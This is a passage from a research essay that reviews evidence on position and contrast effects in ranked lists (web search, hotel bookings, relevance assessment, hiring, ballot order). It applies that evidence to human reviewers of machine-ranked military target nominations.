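Guan and Cutrell, in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank on Web Search* (2007), compared the two kinds of task directly. They gave each of 18 people six tasks to find a particular website and six to find a fact. Each page had one best result, which they placed at rank 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 or 8. Every participant did one task of each kind at each rank. The percentages in the paper work out to the following numbers of people.

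| Rank of the best result | Finding a website: looked at it | Finding a website: clicked it | Finding a fact: looked at it | Finding a fact: clicked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 14 | 17 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 15 | 17 | 6 |
| 4 | 13 | 7 | 16 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The "looked" columns show that attention was limited. When the best result for a factual question was at rank 8, only four people looked at it. But limited attention can't be the only cause, because even among people who looked at the best result, how often they clicked it varied with its rank. When it was at rank 4 of a factual search, 16 of the 18 people looked at it and three clicked it.

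Guan and Cutrell checked whether participants had looked less carefully. People did spend less time on the best result when it was lower down, but the time fell at the same rate in both kinds of task, while clicks fell much more steeply in the factual searches. Guan and Cutrell suggest that people trusted the search engine's order more when looking for facts, and discounted their own sense of which result was better. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants strongly agreed that they expected to find what they wanted in the top five results.

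This is some of the better evidence for inferred ranker authority in web search, but a simpler explanation also fits. A title usually shows whether a result is a company's official site, but seldom whether the page contains a particular date. Someone looking for a fact therefore has to open pages, and may as well begin with the first plausible one. When the best result was at rank 4 or lower, people clicked the top result 46% of the time across both kinds of task. Many of those clicks may have been trials by people who had noticed the better result and meant to come back to it.

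The two explanations have different consequences for a reviewer. A reviewer who simply opens the file at rank 1 before the file at rank 4 can still judge both on their merits, but one who thinks less of the file at rank 4 because the machine put it there may reject it. To distinguish the two explanations, an experiment has to record what people decide after they click.

### What hotel customers did after clicking

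*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) uses data from the travel site Expedia. Between November 2012 and June 2013, Expedia showed some customers hotels in its usual order and others hotels in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches, 31% of them in random order, with an average of 27 hotels on the page. The list showed each hotel's price, stars and review score. Clicking on a hotel led to more pictures, customers' reviews and the option to book.

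When hotels were listed in random order, those at the top were no better than the others but still got more clicks. A hotel in the first five places was about 6 percentage points more likely to be clicked than a similar hotel below rank 20. Once a customer had clicked, rank made no detectable difference to whether they booked. About 6.7% of clicks on randomly ordered hotels ended in a booking. Ursu estimates that moving a hotel down 20 places would change that figure by about 0.02 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.4 points either way.

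Under Expedia's usual ranking, hotels near the top got more clicks and more bookings per click. The difference in bookings per click disappeared when the order was random, so it came from Expedia putting better hotels at the top.

If people treated target nominations as they treated these hotels, rank would affect which files a reviewer opened but not the verdict. The flat booking rate does not completely rule out authority, though, because the hotels people click at the bottom of a list are a selected group. Rank was random among all the hotels on the page, but not among the ones people clicked.

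Suppose that half of the hotels are attractive and half are ordinary. Without any influence from rank, 8% of people who click an attractive hotel book it, and 4% of people who click an ordinary one do. At the top of the list, people click both kinds equally, so 6% of clicks lead to a booking. At the bottom, people are more selective and click three attractive hotels for every ordinary one, so 7% of clicks lead to a booking. Now suppose that people trust the ranking, and that this makes them one-sixth more likely to book anything they click at the top, which raises the rate there from 6% to 7%. Bookings per click are now the same at both ends, so comparing them would not reveal the authority effect.

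Ursu's estimates adjust for the most obvious kind of selection, which is on price, stars, review score, location and other recorded features. They can't adjust for whatever made a hotel appeal to a particular customer. *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings* (Greminger, 2022) found that cheaper products gain more from a high position, so the mix of products that people click can change from rank to rank even when the order is random.

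The customers are a selected group as well. Someone who reads down to the 25th hotel may be keener to book than someone who clicks the first one and leaves, which would also hide an authority effect. Or people who click far down the list may be browsers who rarely book, which would lower the booking rate at the bottom and make the authority effect look stronger than it is. Expedia's data make this hard to check because they include only searches with at least one click and overrepresent searches that ended in a booking.

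Selection could be hiding a modest authority effect in the Expedia data, but almost certainly not a large one. Starting from a booking rate of 6.7%, an effect as large as the one in the target-review example (1 in log-odds either way) would give a rate of about 16% at the top and under 3% at the bottom. For the observed rate to come out flat, selection would have to cancel this sixfold difference almost exactly at every rank, which is hard to believe.

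Authority might be stronger in target review than in hotel booking. By the time customers book, they have seen photographs and other guests' reviews, and they know their own tastes better than Expedia does. A reviewer with a blurred image has less information to weigh against the machine's assessment. Booking is also still a choose-one task, since most customers need one hotel and whether they book the one they clicked depends on what else they think is available.

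### Separating effort from belief

Rank clearly affects what people open. People may open the top items because they take the least effort to reach, or because they believe those items are more likely to be worth a look. Ursu argued that effort was responsible, using data from Expedia, which reserved some places in its list, including the fifth, for advertisements offering an unnamed hotel at a discount. When an advertisement appeared there, the fifth hotel moved down to the sixth place, although it was still the fifth hotel. Its chance of a click fell by about 2 percentage points. Ursu reasoned that customers had no reason to think worse of the hotel, so the drop must come from the extra effort of reaching it.

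The evidence from this test is fairly weak. In the simplest comparison the drop is only marginally significant, though it becomes clearer after adjusting for hotel features. Some customers may have clicked on the advertisement instead, and the data do not include those clicks. The argument also assumes that customers judge a hotel by how many hotels are above it. If they judge it by how far down the screen it is, an advertisement that pushes it down would lower their expectations too. The later journal version of *The Power of Rankings* keeps the conclusion that rankings reduce effort and do not change expectations, but lowers the estimated value of one position from $2.64 to $1.92.

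In *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024) designed an experiment to measure effort and belief separately. They recruited 961 people in the United States to play a shopping game. In each round, participants chose one product from a vertical list of ten. Every product had a visible bonus, worth 20 points on average, and a hidden bonus, worth 40 on average with a standard deviation of 12. Clicking on a product revealed its hidden bonus and cost one point. Participants earned the total value of the product they chose, minus the cost of their clicks, and received $1 for every 400 points over ten rounds.

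The researchers analysed the game with a standard model of search from the economist Martin Weitzman. The model gives each unopened product a score. The score is the value that a person would need to have found already for opening this product to be no longer worth the trouble:

score = a + μ + σ × ζ(c/σ)

Here a is the visible bonus, μ (mu) is the hidden bonus the person expects, σ (sigma) is how much hidden bonuses vary, and c is the cost of opening the product. ζ (zeta) is a function that decreases as the cost rises. The best strategy is to open products from highest score to lowest and stop after finding one worth more than the highest score among the unopened products.

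With the numbers in the game, ζ is almost 1, so a product with a visible bonus of 20 scores 20 + 40 + 12 = 72. A participant whose best product so far is worth 70 should open it, and one who has already found one worth 75 should stop.

Suppose that a product near the bottom of the list is more tiresome to reach, so that opening it feels like losing 2 points instead of 1. Its score falls to about 67. The score would also fall to about 67 if opening the product still felt like losing 1 point but the participant expected products at that rank to have a hidden bonus of 35 instead of 40. The participant would open the same products in the same order either way, so nobody could tell from the clicks alone whether effort or belief was responsible.

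To separate the effects of expectation and effort, Fong and colleagues divided the participants into three groups. One group of 314 people saw an informative order, with the highest hidden bonuses generally near the top, and another 330 people saw a random order. Neither group knew how the lists were arranged. The remaining 317 saw a random order and knew it was random, so they had no reason to expect more from the top, and any preference they showed for it should come from effort.

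All three groups favoured products near the top of the list. In both groups with a random order, moving a product down one rank reduced its chance of a click as much as cutting its visible bonus by 0.3 points. With the informative order, the drop was equivalent to a cut of 0.55 points. The three groups behaved alike in the first round, so people in the informative-order group learned their extra preference for the top by playing, rather than starting with the belief that the first product on an unfamiliar list must be the best.

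It is more surprising that the preference remained among people who knew the order was random. They knew that no ranker had judged the products, so they can't have been deferring to one. Scrolling doesn't explain the preference well either, because all ten products were visible at once on a standard screen, according to the *Online Appendix to Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* by Fong, Natan and Pantle. The most likely reason is that people read from the top and act before they have read everything. Participants in this group should have started with the product that had the highest visible bonus, but they did so in only 44% of rounds. A target reviewer who knows the queue is in random order might still pay more attention to the top out of the same habit.

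The 2024 draft also estimated that, under the informative order, effort explained 35% of the gap in clicks between the first and last products and belief explained 65%. The model that produced those figures has since been dropped. A cruder comparison of 0.3 with 0.55 would make effort slightly more than half of the effect. The split would not carry over to other lists, because the share due to belief depends on how informative the order is and how long people have had to notice.

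### When the order changes without warning

In the first study, it made no difference whether people knew that the order was random. This doesn't show that researchers can always measure effort by secretly shuffling a list, because the participants had never seen these lists before and had no beliefs about them to carry over. Expedia's customers may have used the site for years. If nobody told them the order was random, some of their clicks on the top hotels may have come from what they had learned about Expedia's usual ranking.

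Fong and colleagues tested this in a second study with 3,533 people, 20 products per list and 15 rounds. For some groups, the order was informative for five or ten rounds, then became random without notice. In the eleventh round, people whose order had just changed after ten informative rounds clicked the top product as often as people whose order was still informative, and were 50% more likely to click it than people who had known all along that the order was random. A researcher who saw only that round and knew that the order was random would have attributed the whole effect to effort.

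People then adjusted over several rounds. When their first click revealed a disappointing bonus, they opened more products. Among people whose order stayed informative, a high bonus at one rank made them more likely to return to that rank in the next round, but had no detectable effect on whether they tried the ranks just above and below it.

In two other groups, the new order put the two products with the lowest hidden bonuses at the top, as a shop might do with goods it especially wanted to sell. A model that attributed the whole position effect to shoppers saving effort predicted that they would lose 3.3% of the value they got from shopping. A model in which shoppers gradually learned to distrust the top predicted a loss of 0.84%. The predictions differ because people who click the top item out of trust will eventually stop if the items there are bad, while people who click it to save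 effort will continue.

This suggests a way to use a secret shuffle on a real review queue. On the first day, the position effect would reflect both effort and the reviewers' beliefs about the ranking. The part due to belief would fade over the following weeks, leaving the part due to effort. But the method depends on feedback, which participants in the shopping game got immediately because the hidden bonus appeared as soon as they clicked. A target reviewer may not find out for months, if ever, whether a nomination was valid. Reviewers could therefore keep trusting the top of the list throughout the test, and anyone running it would mistake that trust for effort.

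Asking reviewers whether they trust the ranking might not reveal whether it influences them. In the second study, Fong and colleagues asked participants to predict the hidden bonuses at ranks 1, 10 and 20 before the first round and again after the 15th and last. By the end, people who had seen informative lists were no more likely than anyone else to say that the ranks differed, even though their clicks showed that they had learned to favour the top. The researchers suggest that the reward for a correct answer may have been too small, or the question too confusing. People may also pick up a habit of favouring the top without forming a belief that they could put into words. A reviewer with such a habit could honestly say that the machine's ranking hadn't influenced them.

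*Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, a version that *Management Science* has accepted, keeps the two main conclusions, that effort and belief both contribute and that a short secret shuffle does not separate them. The small payments in the game do not seem to explain the results. In a follow-up experiment described in the appendix, the researchers raised the expected return from searching about fourfold. People opened more products, but the effect of position stayed the same. This gives some reason to doubt that position bias will vanish in target review because the stakes are so high, although money in a shopping game is a poor stand-in for lives.

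### Choices after looking, and other layouts

In rounds of the shopping game where participants had opened at least two products, they chose the one with the largest total bonus 93% of the time. Rank can't have distorted many of these choices, whatever its effect on clicks, which agrees with the flat booking rate at Expedia. However, the game made the decision easy, because each product's value was a number on the screen and participants only had to add two numbers and compare the totals. A reviewer deciding whether a shape under a tarpaulin is a missile launcher has no such number, which leaves more room for the machine's assessment to influence the decision.

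How steeply attention falls with rank also depends on how many results are visible without scrolling and on whether opening an item carries a penalty. Among the students who used Google normally, attention dropped after about the sixth result, the last one visible without scrolling. Ranks 6 to 10 received fairly equal attention. In a small pilot of the shopping game where clicks were free, participants opened between 4.5 and 7.4 products per round on average, depending on the group, compared with about two when they lost a point for each click. They opened every product in 12% of rounds, compared with 0.1% in the main study.

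A review system can differ from a search page even more than the carousels in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* do, because carousel users are still only choosing what to click. If the system automatically opens each file in turn, the reviewer no longer decides what to open, which was the only decision that rank measurably changed in the hotel data. The click experiments are a much better guide to which files will go unread if the system shows a list of thumbnails and lets the reviewer choose which files to open.

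## Experiments in which every item is judged

Search companies can't tell from clicks alone whether a result was good, so they also pay people to read documents and judge each one, which researchers call relevance assessment. An assessor sees a search query, usually with a sentence about what the searcher wants to know, and marks each document on a list as relevant or not. The assessor must judge every document and can mark any number as relevant, so the task is much closer to target review than clicking is.

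The list comes from a method called pooling. Several teams run their own search systems on the same query, and the organisers merge the top results from each system into one pool, often of about 200 documents. The organisers then choose the order in which assessors see the documents, and two well-known evaluation programmes take opposite approaches. TREC, in the United States, hides how the systems ranked the documents, because an assessor who knew that many systems had placed a document near the top might overrate it, which is the effect of inferred ranker authority. NTCIR, in Japan, starts with the documents that the most systems returned, hoping that assessors will quickly learn what a relevant document looks like.

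### The same documents in two orders

Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2022), in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, compared showing judges documents in random order with showing them the documents most likely to be relevant first. They hired 24 computer science students to judge the document pools for 160 queries, a total of 32,375 query-document pairs. Eight students judged each pair, four in each order, which produced 259,000 judgments. Every student worked with both orders, and none knew that the experiment was about order.

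The students could mark a document "highly relevant", "relevant" or "nonrelevant", or report that it had failed to load. They could judge documents in any order, but the software moved them to the next one after each judgment, so they usually worked from top to bottom. They saw no machine-generated scores or recommendations.

| | Random order | Likeliest first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per document | 14.6 seconds | 14.6 seconds |
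| Average time to find the first highly relevant document | 308 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Agreement between assessors (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Positive verdicts by rank | No clear trend | More near the top |

The second row covers only the 32 queries with usable times in every set of verdicts. About 35% of all verdicts were positive, and that share was similar in both orders.

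Random ordering made the documents at each rank equally good on average, so the experiment directly tests whether rank alone changes verdicts. Sakai and colleagues saw no clear trend over the first 128 ranks. With 640 verdicts at each rank, they would probably have seen a steady fall of ten percentage points from top to bottom. Clicks on search results, by contrast, fall steeply within the first few ranks.

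A flat rate doesn't prove that the students read the last documents as carefully as the first, since guessing at their usual rate would also produce a flat rate. The students had some reason to hurry, since they were paid for 20 seconds per document however long they took. Comparing the four students' agreement at the top and bottom of the same random list would help to settle this, because they should agree less when they judge carelessly.

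Paid judges seem to skim as they tire. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) analysed routine work by people paid hourly to rate results for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The judges saw queries and documents in random order. As a session went on, they spent less time on each label, varied their scores less, and gave slightly higher scores, by about one point in a hundred for each hour of work. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a tired judge finds it easier to assume a document is adequate than to check it, although the interface may also have made high scores easier to click. If target reviewers tire in the same way, items at the bottom of a long queue would be approved more often, but the effect at Bing was small.

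### Better documents or kinder verdicts?

When the documents most likely to be relevant came first, students gave more positive judgments near the top of the list. Sakai and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The top documents may have been better, since search systems are right fairly often, or the students may have overrated the documents they saw early.

The data could separate these explanations, because four other students judged each of the same documents in a random list. Suppose that students called 70% of the documents at the top of the prioritised lists relevant. If the other students also called 70% of those documents relevant, the whole surplus comes from better documents. If they called only 60% relevant, being at the top added 10 points. If they called 80% relevant, students were stricter at the top, and the surplus arose despite the documents' position.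 Sakai and colleagues have released the labels, so anyone could make this comparison, but in their paper they plot only the totals at each rank.

*On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (2023), a smaller follow-up, examined how relevant the top documents really were. Sakai, Tao and colleagues wrote 50 queries about things they wanted to know and judged the pools themselves, 25 in each order. They marked 31% of documents relevant in each order. The relevant documents again clustered near the top only when those most likely to be relevant came first. The researchers concluded that the top documents are often truly relevant, since the person who wrote a query should know what answers it.

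That is probably right, but overrating is still possible, because the researchers judged the top documents in the order under test and nobody judged the same pool in both orders. The researchers also changed their minds about almost half of the documents that they had rejected and hired assessors had accepted, when they went back to them. The choice of assessor made far more difference than the order did. On the same 50 pools, students marked 46% of documents relevant, while professional labellers marked 36%.

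Some indirect evidence suggests that order changed the verdicts in the larger experiment. The labels were meant for ranking search systems, so Sakai and colleagues ranked 36 systems eight times, once with each set of labels. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. On a standard measure of search quality, tau averaged 0.89 between two random-order sets, 0.92 between two prioritised sets, and 0.84 between a random-order set and a prioritised set. All eight sets covered the same documents, so if order had no effect on verdicts, the last figure should have been about as high as the others.

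But with only four sets in each order, one or two unusual sets could produce that gap. One of the random-order sets agreed as well with the prioritised sets as with the other random-order sets (0.88 on average in both cases).

Another of their tests hints at the direction of the change. Some documents had come from only one team's systems, which put them near the bottom of the prioritised lists. Sakai and colleagues removed each team's unique documents in turn and ranked the systems again. The rankings changed less with each of the four prioritised sets than with any of the random ones. This would happen if students approved fewer of those documents when they came late in a prioritised list, and it fits the researchers' view that prioritising makes assessors favour documents that many systems return. But rankings also change less when the systems' scores are further apart, so this is at best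 suggestive evidence of overrating at the top.

Even if students overrated the top documents, they may have had reasons other than trust in a ranker, since nobody told them that a machine had sorted the list. They might have noticed that some lists started well and learned to expect less lower down. Or the first good documents might have shaped their idea of relevance, so that unusual ones later seemed irrelevant. NTCIR's organisers want assessors to learn from the early documents in this way, but the same effect could make a target reviewer too quick to reject a launcher that doesn't resemble the first few.

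All the figures above come from the corrected version of the study, dated November 2022. A serious software bug affected the results in the original journal article, as Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2022) explain in *Corrected Evaluation Results*. The software identified each document by its query and rank, but each query had two lists, so rank 7 could refer to two different documents. It therefore attached the random-order verdicts to the wrong documents, which spoiled any comparison of how people judged the same document in the two orders. The team noticed the bug only when its members judged documents themselves and examined their disagreements with the hired assessors.

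### The effect of what came before

An assessor's judgment of one document may also depend on the documents before it. Eisenberg and Barry (1988) gave people 15 printed document descriptions for a single topic, ordered from best to worst or from worst to best, and asked them to rate each one on a seven-point scale. According to Sakai and colleagues, who review this early work, people avoided very high and very low ratings at first, apparently to save them for later documents, so they underrated the best documents when those came first.

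Huang and Wang (2004) ran a similar experiment with lists of between 5 and 75 documents. The order made no difference with 5 documents or with 75. They attributed the result with 75 documents to exhaustion, suggesting that people given that many stop thinking carefully about any of them.

This kind of hedging may not carry over to target review. Sakai and colleagues think the seven-point scale mainly caused it, because it is hard to give a seven before seeing the rest of the list. A reviewer who can only approve or reject has no top score to save for later items, unless approvals are scarce.

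Later experiments give stronger evidence because they kept the documents the same and changed only what surrounded them. Scholer and colleagues (2013) had people judge 48 documents on each of three topics. The first 20 were of high, medium or low quality, depending on the group, and the other 28 were the same for everyone. People who had started with good documents gave lower ratings to the other 28 than people who had started with poor ones. Thomas and colleagues put the gap at about 0.3 points on a four-point scale.

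Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, found a similar effect on the verdicts themselves. Assessors judged the same documents mixed in with different sets of other documents. Assessors who saw them among documents picked at random, or picked because a classifier was unsure about them, called them relevant at a rate of 0.54. The rate was 0.42 for assessors who saw them among documents that were likely to be relevant.

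People approved the documents less often when the neighbouring documents were the sort a good ranker would put at the top, which is the opposite of what authority predicts. Roegiest and Cormack note that this agrees with *Human performance and retrieval precision revisited* (2010), in which Smucker and Jethani reported that people were more likely to call a document relevant when most of the list was poor.

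These experiments don't show how quickly the standard changes. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy that began as a government unit, studied this in a hiring test. About 150 reviewers read 80 real applicants' anonymous answers to four work-related questions and rated each answer from one to five stars. Every reviewer saw the answers to each question in a different random order.

An average answer got fewer stars right after an excellent answer and more stars right after a poor one. The increase after a poor answer was larger than the decrease after an excellent one, and it extended to the second and third answers after the poor one. The order was random, so it is unlikely that better answers just happened to follow weaker ones.

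The first answer in a batch also had an advantage, averaging 3.52 stars against 3.35 for answers in general. That difference was as large as the gap between the best and 12th-best candidates. The advantage returned at the start of each new question. Reviewers' scores were also further from the consensus at the beginning of the first batch, probably because reviewers were still working out what a typical answer looked like. Since the order was random, the advantage can be explained without assuming that reviewers neglected answers lower down or trusted a machine's ranking.

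A high approval rate at rank 1 is therefore weak evidence that reviewers trust the machine. The evidence would be stronger if the advantage extended to ranks 2 to 10, or if it stayed at rank 1 when a reviewer started the shift halfway down the queue. An advantage that comes from being read first should instead move to the nomination where the reviewer starts.

### Results in the other direction

Some studies have found that verdicts shift towards the previous verdict rather than away from it. Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment by Shokouhi and colleagues in which people judged two documents for the same query. After a "perfect" first document, they were much more likely to call the second one "perfect", though after a "bad" one they leaned towards "good". Carterette and Soboroff found that TREC assessors who had just marked a document relevant were 22% more likely, in relative terms,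 to mark the next one relevant.

The TREC figure may partly reflect how the lists were sorted. TREC used to order pools by document identifier, which Sakai and colleagues note can put documents from the same source together. If one article from a specialist journal is relevant, the next one from that journal may well be relevant too, in which case an assessor is right to give both the same verdict.

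At Bing, a judge's first label of a session also tended to match the later ones. Later "perfect" labels were about 47% more common than usual in sessions that began with a "perfect", and later "bad" labels were about 9% more common in sessions that began with a "bad". Some of this pattern would appear even if the first document had no influence, because generous judges are more likely both to start with a "perfect" and to give more of them later.

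The experiment by Shokouhi and colleagues is harder to discount. Its result may differ from Scholer's because of how many documents people had already seen. After one document, an assessor has only the previous label as a reference point, and the next document may seem similar enough to deserve the same label. After 20 documents, the assessor has a sense of what the list contains and can tell when a new document falls short of it. A target reviewer working through a long queue has usually seen many items already, so contrast is the more likely effect in target review, though not a certain one.

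Language models can show a contrast effect too when they judge several documents at once. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had four models score batches of passages. Each batch began with four or eight passages that were either very good or useless, followed by a set of fairly good ones. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller of two Llama 2 models scored the fairly good passages lower after very good ones than after useless ones. The larger Llama 2 model did so only in the shortest batches, and in the longest it slightly favoured passages that followed very good ones. Chen, Fang and colleagues (December 2025) tried to reduce the effect by telling models to imitate people with particular personalities. Telling them to act like someone emotionally stable reduced it in six of eight set-ups for each of three models, but the researchers didn't check whether the scores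 became more accurate. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### When valid items become rare

Moving down a sorted queue changes the previous few nominations and also makes valid nominations rarer. This rarity can affect what people count as valid.

Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Neither warning people about this nor paying them to be consistent prevented it. Similarly, when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer, people began to judge milder ones as threatening or unethical.

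The experiment with threatening faces closely resembles target review. A reviewer who has seen no obvious missile launcher for an hour may start to see one in a shape that they would have rejected at the start of the queue. This could happen even if the reviewer checked every file and did not trust the machine.

Rarity also gives people a good reason to say yes less often. If only one nomination in ten is valid at the bottom of the queue, an ambiguous image there is less likely to show a real target than the same image at the top, so a sensible reviewer would demand more evidence. Reviewers can learn this from experience, without knowing how the machine sorted the list. In Levari's experiments, people instead said yes more readily as targets became rarer, but blueness and threat may be partly relative, unlike the presence of a launcher. A reviewer who regularly learned which nominations were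 valid might have less trouble keeping to a fixed standard.

People can also make more mistakes when most items are valid. In *Effect of Prevalence on Relevance Assessing Behaviour*, Jethani (2011) had people judge sets in which 10%, 50% or 90% of the documents were relevant. They made the most mistakes in the 90% sets and the fewest in the 50% sets, although the difference between 10% and 50% was not statistically significant. Approving every document in the 90% sets would have given an error rate of only 10%, so a careful reader can do worse there than someone who approves everything without reading. The total number of mistakes doesn't show whether people mostly rejected relevant documents, which would suggest that their standard had become too strict.

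### What contrast predicts for a sorted queue

If the machine's strongest nominations come first, contrast effects should make reviewers stricter near the top and more lenient further down. The opposite should happen if reviewers treat a high rank as evidence that an item is good.

The rates from Roegiest and Cormack give a rough idea of the size of the contrast effect. The gap between 0.54 and 0.42 is about 0.48 in log-odds. Suppose that contrast subtracts half of this gap from the log-odds of approval at the top of the queue and adds half at the bottom, and that 90 of the first 100 nominations are valid but only 10 of the last 100 are. The table applies these assumptions to the reviewer from the earlier examples, who normally approves 90% of valid nominations and 20% of invalid ones. The authority row uses the earlier assumption of a shift of 1 in log-odds either way.

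| Effect of position | Valid and invalid approved, top | Valid and invalid approved, bottom | Wrong approvals in first 100 | Wrong approvals in last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% and 20% | 90% and 20% | 2 | 18 |
| Contrast | 88% and 16% | 92% and 24% | 2 | 22 |
| Authority | 96% and 40% | 77% and 8% | 4 | 8 |

Contrast has a much weaker effect than authority in this example, but it does harm at the bottom of the ranking, where few people would look for it. Most invalid nominations are there, so even a slightly more lenient standard lets through four more of them. Contrast also causes the reviewer to miss about two more valid nominations at the top. Authority doubles the wrong approvals at the top and more than halves them at the bottom. When the ranking is good, a reviewer has reason to require less evidence at the top and more at the bottom, but contrast leads the reviewer to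 do the opposite.

None of this would be visible in raw approval rates, because contrast changes them only from 83% to 80% in the first 100 nominations and from 27% to 31% in the last 100.

The prediction also depends on how long a reviewer remembers earlier nominations. If only the last two or three matter, as the hiring experiment suggests, the reviewer's standard falls as the quality of the queue falls, and the reviewer is most lenient at the end. If the whole shift matters, the standard falls less, because the strong early nominations still influence later decisions. If the first 20 nominations set the standard permanently, it hardly changes with rank after that, but the reviewer approves fewer nominations overall than in a random order. The experiments by Sakai and colleagues give little support to this last possibility, because assessors in both experiments approved about the same share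 of documents whether or not the best came first.

Contrast also depends on how the queue is sorted. In a queue sorted by military value, the evidence for nominations does not necessarily get weaker further down, so reviewers would have no reason to relax their standard of proof. They might still relax it if they confuse a target's value with the validity of its nomination, so that a minor target with decent evidence seems poor next to an important one.

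Authority and contrast can offset each other. If a trial found that reviewers treated the same nominations alike at the top and the bottom of a sorted queue, they might be ignoring rank, or they might be trusting the machine's ranking but judging nominations near the top more harshly because the others around them are strong. Shuffling the queue averages out contrast, because the nominations at every rank then follow a similar mix. If reviewers aren't told about the shuffle, any remaining preference for the top can't come from contrast. If they are told, authority should disappear as well, so a remaining effect is more likely to come from fatigue, the advantage of going first or uneven attention.

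Contrast can also be measured without shuffling. An experimenter could plant the same test nominations near the top of some sorted queues and near the bottom of others, then tell half of the reviewers that the nominations are sorted by the machine's confidence and the other half that they are in order of arrival. Both groups would see the same sequence, so contrast and fatigue should affect them equally, and any difference between the groups would come from their beliefs about the order. The trial would have to be short, because reviewers in the second group would soon notice that the nominations were getting worse.

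## Ballots and case lists: yes-or-no decisions in the field

An American ballot often contains both kinds of task. For most offices, voters choose one candidate from a list. Many states also ask them to vote yes or no on propositions, such as constitutional amendments or bonds that let the government borrow money for a stated purpose. Voters can approve as many propositions as they like, so this part of the ballot is close to item-by-item review, except that they may leave any question blank.

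### Choosing among candidates

California has used a lottery to order candidates since 1975. Officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random and list the names by that shuffled alphabet. In statewide races the order also rotates, so the name at the top in one district goes to the bottom in the next. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) used these lotteries to study 473 candidates in 80 statewide races between 1978 and 2002. The table shows how many percentage points candidates gained where their names came first. For party primaries, the figures are percentage points of the party's own vote.

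| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| Republicans | −0.06 | 2.2 |
| Minor parties | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 6.6 |
| No party label | 2.0 | 3.4 |

In a general election, most voters can choose between the main candidates by party label alone, but in a primary all the candidates share a label, so voters have to find out more. Ho and Imai explain the pattern with a simple model of limited attention, in which reading about each further candidate takes effort and voters stop when the effort outweighs the likely benefit.

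Even a random ballot order can give a misleading estimate of position bias. In the 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush did about 9.5 points better in the California districts where he was listed first than in those where he was listed last, and an earlier study attributed this to ballot order. But the state draws only one order per election and rotates it across districts, and Bush happened to be listed first in districts with more registered Republicans. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all other places combined, the gap shrank to about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance. A trial that shuffled a review queue once and gave every reviewer the same list would have a similar weakness, because the strongest nominations might have landed near the top by chance.

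Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, studied 23,000 local elections in California over three decades. Being listed first added 1.5 points on average. It added almost nothing in mayoral races and up to 4 points in races that few people follow, such as public finance officer. Incumbents gained about three times as much from being first as other candidates did. In races without an incumbent, candidates whose job suited the office, such as teachers running for a school board, gained two to four times as much as candidates with no relevant experience. Firoozi and Carney conclude that many voters scan the list for the first person who seems qualified.

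That pattern looks more like limited attention than authority. In the earlier worked example with rejection as the default, fuller attention at the top helped valid nominations more, while authority helped invalid ones more. The election evidence is not decisive, though. Strong candidates could gain more percentage points from first place even if it influenced voters' opinion of every candidate equally, because the same shift in log-odds adds more points to a candidate with 40% of the vote than to one with 5%.

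### Voters with votes to spare

*On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* (Meredith and Salant, 2012) examined 7,846 elections for California city councils and school boards. The first candidate on the list won 55.1% of the time, compared with the 50.3% that would have been expected if order had no effect. Candidates listed first therefore won about one in ten of the elections they would otherwise have lost.

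Many of these elections filled two or three seats at once, and each voter had as many votes as seats. Suppose a voter reads from the top and votes for every acceptable candidate until the votes run out. The table shows how often such a voter would vote for the candidate at each rank if there are six candidates and each has a 50% chance of being acceptable.

| Votes available | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 | Rank 6 |
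|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Three | 50% | 50% | 50% | 44% | 34% | 25% |
| Six | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If voters read down the list and vote for each acceptable candidate until they run out of votes, then with one vote their behavior matches the cascade model. With three votes, order makes no difference until rank 4, because nobody can run out before then. Meredith and Salant point out that a voter who casts only two of three votes must have read the whole list and found just two acceptable candidates. When a lottery sets the order, those two are equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so any order effect must come from voters who used all their votes.

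A reviewer with no cap on approvals is like the voter with six votes. If a commander allows only three approvals, the middle row applies, and the nomination at rank 6 is half as likely to be approved as the one at rank 1. An informal cap would work the same way. A reviewer might feel, for example, that approving more than three or four nominations in a row looks careless.

The argument makes two predictions about elections, and both failed. First, when voters have at least two votes, candidates listed first and second should do equally well, but in races with at least two winners and two losers, the candidate listed first won 52.3% of the time and the one listed second 45.4%. Second, candidates listed third should trail those listed second by more when voters have two votes than when they have three, but Meredith and Salant found no sign of this.

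Confusion about the number of votes can't explain the results either, although some voters may not have realised that they had more than one. In a sample of ballots from a school board election with three votes per person, 66% of those who voted in the race used all three and 25% used only one. If everyone had cast a single vote for the first acceptable candidate, the gap between second and third place would have been about three-quarters of the gap between first and second, but it was only about one-fifth.

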